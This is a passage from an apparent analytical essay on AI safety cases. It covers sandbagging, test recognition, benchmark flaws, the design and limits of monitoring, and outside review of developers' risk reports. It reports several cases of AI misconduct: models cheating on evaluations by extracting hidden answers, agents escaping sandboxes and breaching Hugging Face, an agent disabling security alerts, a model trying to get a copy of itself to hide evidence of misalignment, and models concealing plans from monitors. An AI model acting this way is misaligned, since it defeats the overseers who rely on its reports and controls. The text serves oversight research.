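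Results from a series of models might avoid this problem. If weak models, which probably can't sandbag, do badly and later models gradually do better, then a strong model scoring well below the trend gives reason to suspect sandbagging. This assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly and that no model learns to imitate the expected trend. Both assumptions are open to question, but neither requires assuming that the model lacks situational awareness.

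Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards of a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. They note that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim for them before they began and was able to comment on a draft.

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, from five months before the review, Google DeepMind calls research on these tests "nascent" and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting risk to them. That suggests a research exercise more than a finished justification for deployment. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. On 17 April 2026, the company updated a post (Google DeepMind, 2025) to announce "tracked capability levels" in some domains, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes one for stealth and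 situational awareness.

### Models that recognise tests

The concern that a model may recognize when it is being tested has become more serious since Phuong and colleagues wrote. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

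METR is nevertheless somewhat reassured. The misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI caught it, so METR thinks OpenAI would probably have caught worse tendencies too. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

A clean result alone can't show whether the model behaves well or hides its behaviour well. For the coding agent, even a one in ten chance that a leaky agent recognised the tests limited what any number of clean tasks could show. METR thinks that settling the question requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testing before deployment does not normally provide. The argument that overt misbehaviour is reassuring is also limited, because nobody knows how many incidents OpenAI missed besides those it caught.

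One response is to make tests more realistic. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* extends Google DeepMind's earlier evaluations from what models can do to what they would do. One method gives a model working as a coding agent a chance to undermine the safeguards that oversee it, in a setting based on real code from the company's alignment research. A test built from real work should be harder to recognise as a test than an invented one. But someone still has to check whether the model recognised it, and the most obvious way is to read the model's reasoning.

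Whether a model can recognise a test also matters more when a safety case relies on the model's tendencies rather than its inabilities. To mislead testers about its abilities, a model has to fail convincingly at something it could do, but to mislead them about its tendencies, it only has to behave well during the test. As models improve, fewer inability arguments will hold, and developers will have to rely more on tests of tendency, which a model can easily pass if it recognises them.

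### Two evaluations that changed meaning

In the summer of 2026, checks on two widely used measurements overturned what their results had seemed to show.

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

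| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer notes that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the standard method. When METR discarded the cheating, it had no data left on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

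Counting a cheat as a failure is sensible if the purpose is to measure honest work. It is the least cautious choice for an inability argument, which claims that a model can't do a task, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. The model has also shown that it can find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings, which is worrying in itself. Counting every cheat as a success can overstate the model's ability, since copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out.

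METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but it depends on the quality of those benchmarks and on the model being close to the trend. A safety case that cited only the 11.3-hour figure would rely on a number that METR doesn't trust.

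The other measurement is SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. A model has to add a feature, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark that had become contaminated. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation after an audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

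An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the whole set. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent of the whole set. Some of the hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct work failed, while others checked too little and let incomplete work pass. Some instructions left out requirements or misled the model.

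The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. So a high score did not reliably show ability, and a model might have failed any given task because the test was faulty.

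The audit needs checking too. The agents and the engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks among the other 445. The engineers were also more than twice as likely as the agents to pick out tests that checked too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That figure wouldn't include tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two audits' results may be closer than they look.

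OpenAI connects the audit with safety because flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases and the company uses evaluation results in its deployment decisions. It also points out that better models have made faults in benchmarks easier to find, which is an advantage. In this audit, the engineers provided a useful check on the agents. The recommendation was clearly a mistake, even though the audit did not settle exactly how many tasks were broken.

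### Have AI safety cases drifted from safety practice?

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Developers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if developers also adopt those industries' techniques, and that developers who don't should call their documents something else.

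Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases neglect most of a system's life, partly by relying on tests of the finished product. In established practice, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why. Feakins and colleagues also object to defining harm only as catastrophe, and ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

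The review of the scheming case supports much of this criticism. Barrett and colleagues found no hazard log, no target for reducing risk and no explanation of why Google DeepMind's acknowledged doubts were acceptable. The two papers are only partly independent evidence, since both judge AI by the standards of safety engineering. But the missing explanation would be a fault by any standard, because without it a reader can't tell whether anyone decided that the risk from sandbagging was small enough to accept.

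Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on how much older methods would help. Their argument needs more evidence from other industries than exists, since researchers have rarely measured what safety cases contribute to safety. The methods also depend on knowing which engineering decisions make a system safer. Aircraft engineers have learned this over decades, but AI developers mostly find out by testing the finished model.

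In one of their own examples, they describe a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, as a way of reducing risk because it cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both percentages come from evaluations, so if the training also made the model better at recognising tests, the true reduction could be much smaller. A record of how the developer trained the model would then add little to the evaluations, because the evidence that the training worked has the same weakness.

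Other decisions during development leave a different kind of evidence. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer could alter the early stages of training to limit what a model knows about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They accept that no developer can remove all such information from so much data, and a model might work out some of what is missing. But people can inspect the training data, and a model can't make the data look cleaner by sandbagging. If a safety case combined this inspection with evaluations, doubt about whether the model had recognised a test would be less likely to overturn it.

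## AI safety cases that rest on monitors

A developer that cannot show that its model is harmless may instead argue that a monitor will catch the model if it misbehaves. Because the monitor watches the model's real work, the developer doesn't have to argue that test tasks resemble that work. The reviewer must then assess the monitor rather than the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* quotes OpenAI's view that the industry has not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

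Much of the recent evidence about monitors goes back to an incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they reached test solutions in a database, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

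### What "the monitor will catch it in time" assumes

A monitor can support a safety case only if it is running. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the July evaluation. An outside review also found that the company's monitoring may have missed some internal activity it was supposed to cover. A recall figure describes only the activity the monitor reads, so it doesn't reveal gaps like these.

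The monitor must also have good recall on real problems. The invented company's monitor caught 95 of 100 leaks, but staff had staged all 100. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however well its developer has tested it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in March 2026 OpenAI admitted it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic.

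Whether the monitor lets staff intervene in time depends on the total of several delays. In frontier training runs, OpenAI's monitor reads an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its work so far. The company is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, and a serious alert typically reaches staff within another 15 minutes. Under a rule OpenAI set in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

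These delays come to about 75 minutes. The agents in July took more than 30 hours to get from the sandbox to Hugging Face's systems, so 75 minutes would have been fast enough. The coding agent, however, could send out a confidential file in seconds. Its monitor might still support the company's claim that no leak will go unnoticed, but detecting the leak wouldn't get the file back.

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. OpenAI gets too many false alarms to page people around the clock for everything. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page staff during working hours, and paging is off for internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which is the nearest real equivalent to the agent in the invented example.

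Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 transcripts a day, one of which contains a real leak, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,000 alerts a day, at most one of them real. They would soon stop reading the alerts carefully, and the monitor's recall would no longer matter much.

An agent that isn't scheming can also stop a monitor's alerts from reaching staff. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

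Finally, the monitor and the people who respond to it need complete and unaltered records. OpenAI recommends write-once storage, which prevents anyone from editing a transcript afterwards but can't recover actions that the transcript never recorded. For sensitive work, OpenAI's system therefore compares transcripts with network logs and other data from outside the conversation. This protects better against missing records, as long as the agent can't alter the logs too.

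### Keeping the model's reasoning honest

According to IT之家, OpenAI's September guidelines let each senior manager who reviews a safety case veto the training run. This makes approval harder to get, but if the managers all read the same monitoring results, a mistake in those results could mislead them all.

The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but only during reinforcement learning, not after a model is deployed. OpenAI wants live monitors with high recall, an alert that reaches a person on call, and an automatic pause before the run does harm. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure this would be enough, but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

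To keep training from weakening the monitor, OpenAI recommends that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work and so determine its reward, should not be given the model's step-by-step reasoning. The danger METR had in mind is that a model penalised for what it writes may learn to hide its plans, and OpenAI has observed agents that hid their plans and kept cheating. Alerts would become rarer whether a model had stopped cheating or had only stopped writing about it, so a company that counted alerts could think its model had improved when its monitor had become less able to catch cheating.

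When a training sample triggers one of OpenAI's monitors, the company also leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training, according to NDTV Profit. The disadvantage is that a successful cheat keeps its reward unless the grader detects it from the model's actions. The guidelines therefore also call for developers to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

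Models probably still face some pressure to hide misbehaviour, because OpenAI also uses the monitors' flags to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A developer that repeatedly keeps the runs with few flags will tend to keep models that misbehave less, but also models that hide their misbehaviour better. Ignoring the flags would be worse, so it is probably best to use them while also looking for misbehaviour in ways that don't depend on the model's reasoning.

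### Stages that filter, and safeguards that back each other up

In October, OpenAI described a monitoring system with four stages. Small classifiers called activation probes check for worrying patterns inside the model as it works. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If this review finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with outside records and decides whether to alert a person. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it watched.

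A problem normally reaches a person only if all four stages pass it on, so they aren't four separate chances to catch it. Frontier training skips the probes, which leaves three stages. If each passed on 95 per cent of real problems and their misses were independent, about 86 per cent would reach a person. A company with 1,000 false alarms a day badly needs the later stages to remove them, but those stages can't recover a problem that an earlier stage dropped.

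Where OpenAI uses the probes, it checks for misses by sending the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity they did not flag. Suppose the probes clear a million transcripts and the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the 50,000 it samples. By the same arithmetic that limits what 300 clean tasks can show, there could still be about 60 real problems in the million. This also assumes the reviewer is right about all 50,000, since any problem that both it and the probes miss is not counted.

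Unlike these stages, safeguards of different kinds can back each other up. In November, OpenAI described combining alignment training, sandboxing and monitoring so that if one fails, another may prevent or limit the harm. The company relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a new model will behave. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox.

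### What the replay and the September incident show

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July with the new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop them. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

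The timing is impressive, because even if the staff had taken ten hours to respond, they would have had most of a day left. The replay also used a real incident, so the usual complaint about staged problems doesn't apply. OpenAI can rerun it whenever it changes the monitors to check that they still catch the same problem.

The replay is much weaker evidence about recall, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what had happened. A confirmation measure shows why this matters. Suppose that a monitor able to catch most future escapes had a 99 per cent chance of passing the replay, and that one good only at catching escapes like July's had a 90 per cent chance. Passing would be just 1.1 times as likely for the better monitor, so it would hardly help to distinguish them. If both monitors had existed before July, the narrow one might have had a 30 per cent chance of catching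 the escape, and an alert would have been over three times as likely from the better one. These figures are invented, but the ratio would fall in this way for any monitor whose builders had already seen the test.

A recording also can't show how agents would have reacted if they had noticed the new monitors, and staff who receive one alert during a test may treat it more seriously than the same alert among hundreds. Most importantly, the replay started with the monitors switched on. In July they were off, so the original failure was one of coverage, and the replay doesn't show that the monitors will be running wherever the next incident starts. OpenAI's decision to monitor every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, is better evidence on that point.

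A live incident in September was a fairer test. During training, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address lookup system, and reached the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. The combined safeguards worked as intended, since the monitors caught the sandbox's failure and people acted on it.

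But it was one incident. A monitor with a recall of only 5 per cent would have a one in twenty chance of catching it, so one success can't rule out very poor recall with the usual 95 per cent confidence. There is also a selection effect, because OpenAI is much more likely to learn about an escape that its monitors catch than about one they miss.

To measure recall properly, a developer would need to leave the monitor unchanged, collect incidents found in some other way, and count how many the monitor had flagged. OpenAI had a version of this in March, when its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged every case that employees reported independently, along with others. That is encouraging, but employees mostly report conspicuous behavior, and a model trying to hide something would try to hide it from them too. OpenAI also tests its monitors on past incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic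 transcripts, but its October account gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't quantify the monitors' recall.

### A simple safeguard behind a complex one

If neither the agent nor the monitor is reliable enough alone, the company could add a second monitor, but this adds little if the second monitor misses the same things as the first. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when experiments showed that they could not safely assume that two programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the other program is more likely to fail as well.

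Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the formula for two fallible channels:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the two average failure rates, θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure on a particular input, and the covariance term measures how far the same inputs are difficult for both channels. Suppose nine leaks in ten are easy and one is hard, and each monitor misses 1 per cent of the easy leaks and 41 per cent of the hard ones. Each monitor still misses 5 per cent overall, but even if the monitors have no blind spot in common, about 1.7 per cent of leaks get past both, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent for independent monitors.

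Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering whether the second channel is perfect, meaning that no demand will ever make it fail through a design fault. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software had no faults, so the system was instead required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it is perfect.

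Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect is also a fixed fact about B, so A's failure on a particular demand says nothing about it. They can therefore multiply:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If channel A fails once in 100 demands and channel B has a one in ten chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) describe the result as a way to avoid the problem of dependence between two channels that are certainly fallible.

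The 0.001 figure is an average over two possibilities: a 90 per cent chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 10 per cent chance that the pair fails as often as once in 100 demands. A company that deploys the pair gets one of these outcomes, not a system known to fail once in a thousand demands.

The bound also requires that each channel can make the system safe on its own, and that the two share almost nothing. Engineers must test A on demands like those of real use, with a sound way of judging the results. For B they need strong evidence of perfection, such as a precise specification, a proof that the design meets it, and tests without a single failure. Littlewood and Rushby say that any failure in testing destroys the claim of perfection, and that the developers must then replace the whole channel.

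They add a term C for the chance of a mistake common to both channels, such as a wrong requirement or a faulty shared part, so the bound becomes C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). They suggest one in 100,000 for C, based on the limits that British nuclear assessors place on claims of this kind. In the example, this raises the bound only from 0.001 to 0.00101. If C were 0.02, the bound would be 0.021, and improving either channel would barely lower it.

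### Why a learned monitor strains the bound

The coding agent's monitor has already missed five staged leaks, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. With this monitor as channel B, the bound is just the failure rate of channel A. The monitor may still be useful, because the bound assumes the worst about any imperfect channel, but the company can't use this argument to claim credit for it. Retraining the monitor on the five leaks wouldn't help, because nobody has a precise specification of every possible leak against which to prove the new version perfect. Capable models have also evaded monitors in adversarial tests.

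A better use of the result would treat the monitor as channel A and the block on the company's network as channel B, provided that the monitor can stop a leak before the data gets out. If the monitor misses 5 per cent of leaks and there is a one in ten chance that the block has a gap, at most 0.5 per cent of attempted leaks get past both.

Even this assumes that the agent's attempts are independent of the state of the block. That assumption suits a reactor, which can't look for faults in its protection system, but an agent might look for a fault and try to send data only after finding one. Every leak it attempted would then meet a faulty block, and up to 5 per cent would get out.

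| Safeguards | Share of attempted leaks that get past both |
|---|---|
| Two monitors that each miss 5 per cent, independently | 0.25 per cent |
| The same, but one leak in ten is hard for both | About 1.7 per cent |
| The same, with one shared blind spot | Up to 5 per cent |
| One such monitor and a block with a one in ten chance of a gap | At most 0.5 per cent on average |
| The same, but the agent attempts leaks only after finding a gap | Up to 5 per cent |

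One in ten may also be optimistic for the network block. OpenAI's isolated environments failed in July through a previously unknown vulnerability and in September through a misconfiguration. A network block is much simpler than a language model, but it is perfect only if its configuration and every service it lets through are also perfect. OpenAI's attempts to break its own containment are a good way to find gaps, but each gap found shows that the version in use until then was imperfect.

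### When the monitor fails with the system

The most obvious common cause is a shared record. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in sensor data. They take it as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are diverse. Monitors that read the same transcript share a similar weakness. If the agent's transcript omits a leak, they will all miss it, however different they are from each other.

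A monitor may also share its origins with the system it monitors. OpenAI uses its own models as monitors, and models from one company may learn the same mistakes from similar data and training. If neither the agent nor its monitor recognises that a file is confidential, the agent will send it out and the monitor will not flag it. Activation probes are even more closely tied to the model they monitor, because developers train them on its internal states (*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, 2026). Probes may detect things that the model leaves out of its written reasoning, but a change in the model can also change the patterns they rely on.

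Using a different model as the monitor might reduce these shared failures, but it could also lower recall. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that it had written the monitor's instructions with Sol in mind, which accounts for part of the difference. For a company choosing a second monitor, overall recall matters less than how many of the first monitor's misses it catches, which the company would have to measure by running both on the same problems.

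A recall figure measured on one model may be too high for its successor. OpenAI says its advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, and has proposed that the criteria for crossing a first capability threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model. If the invented company replaces the model behind its coding agent, it should stage the leaks again before relying on the old 95 out of 100.

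## Outside reviewers and the person who decides

However many checks a company adds, somebody eventually reads the safety case and is satisfied, and somebody accepts the remaining risk. For the coding agent, an outside engineer might review the case and the company's head of security might sign it. The engineer can raise doubts that the staff missed and compare the case with the company's records, but this helps only if the engineer is competent, sees the right records and has no reason to be lenient. The head of security decides whether to deploy the agent and has to answer for that decision if data leaks, but this is useful only if they understand what they are signing.

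### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published a detailed record of what outside review involves. Since 2025 it has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first two reviews cover sabotage, such as a model planting weaknesses in code or corrupting its successors' training data.

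METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the reviewers its unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, and sample data from its tests. The reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions their judgement would depend on, including that nobody had penalised the model for writing out misaligned reasoning.

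Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, the mistake would probably have stayed in the report. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency but was a limited check on so many answers.

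METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model might hide misaligned goals and recognise tests without writing about either. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios that a model could probably recognise, and they had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about.

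METR also disputed the evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but Anthropic contacted them and reported that all five had changed their answers. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, although it later saw summaries of the exchanges and found no reason to think the pressure was strong.

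Information that eases one of a reviewer's doubts can strengthen another. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had problems nobody had caught.

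Anthropic revised the March report too, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) still recommends that readers use its review of the original version. This is good advice, because the final version doesn't show how much an outsider found wrong with the first. A reader who knows that a few weeks of questions led to eight corrections can better judge how many mistakes may remain.

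### What METR's agreement is worth

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but calls the evidence inadequate. Anthropic again relied mainly on the same survey. The most sceptical option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so even a unanimous result would have left room for a large risk. One of the five employees whom Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question.

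METR writes that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own evaluations, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The March review also drew some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it doesn't exist yet when someone is deciding whether to release a model.

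METR's agreement is informative only if METR would have disagreed about a more dangerous model. The May review is reassuring on this point because METR was willing to reject the company's reasoning in public. So is METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR said that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

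That review came with a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

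Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that they were justified because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He may well be right, since a report that sped up everyone's research would add to the danger it described. But most readers now can't trace the evidence past METR's judgement. They can ask how reliable METR has been, and they know roughly what is missing because METR was free to tell them.

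### Reviewers inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Embedded reviewers can come across things a safety case leaves out, such as a discarded test run in which the coding agent leaked.

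The terms of publication have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in March and May, but didn't. When a company can veto reviews, readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones it stopped. In September, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

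Not every evaluator gets these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs approval to publish.

Even METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. The design matters because METR's 2025 checklist asked how much computation the model performs between the words it writes, where nobody can read its reasoning. A reviewer who can't inspect the design has to take the company's word on that. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

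Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He would still rather have the six than none. His worry about numbers seems right, since people with access to everything still have to choose what to read.

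### Money, commercial ties and the law

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, but says the money should come from pooled or government funds in the long term.

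On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers argued in a letter that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, pay them according to what they find, or have other significant business with them. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging report from Faculty's evaluators could lose their employer a lot of other business, so a favourable one should persuade us less, although this doesn't show that the evaluators will be lenient.

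METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have provided access and computing credits for its work. Perhaps more importantly, the companies choose their evaluators, so a reviewer who is too harsh might not be invited back.

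Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that all this oversight is voluntary. Legislation has begun to change that. California's Senate Bill 53 lets AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, finds that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. A legal duty to undergo independent audits would stop companies from declining them. A public register of auditors would let officials exclude firms with conflicts of interest, but somebody would then have to check the people who keep the register.

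| Arrangement | Doubt it answers | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders review a finished report | The reasons may not support the conclusion | The company's answers, and its choice of what to include |
| Reviewers work inside the company | The company may have left something out | That a small team looks in the right places |
| The company cannot veto publication | Readers may see only favourable reviews | The reviewers' reading of redacted evidence |
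| Reviewers have no financial stake | Reviewers may gain by approving | The reviewers' competence |
| The law requires audits by registered auditors | The company may refuse an audit or choose a lenient auditor | The officials who set the standards and keep the register |

Each arrangement still requires trust in something different, so a company that wanted to mislead the public would find it harder to defeat several at once.

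Some findings also require much less trust in the reviewer than others. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI can try those attacks itself, so it hardly matters whether the two reviewers are well funded or well connected. The value of a report that finds nothing serious, however, depends entirely on who looked, how hard, and at what. Reviewers are therefore most convincing when they find faults, though a company usually wants their approval.

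### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood their system, because they could hardly have written it without that understanding. This is less true when language models can write fluent arguments and companies are in a hurry. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore propose documenting the understanding itself. Barrett and Bloomfield also worked on the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case.

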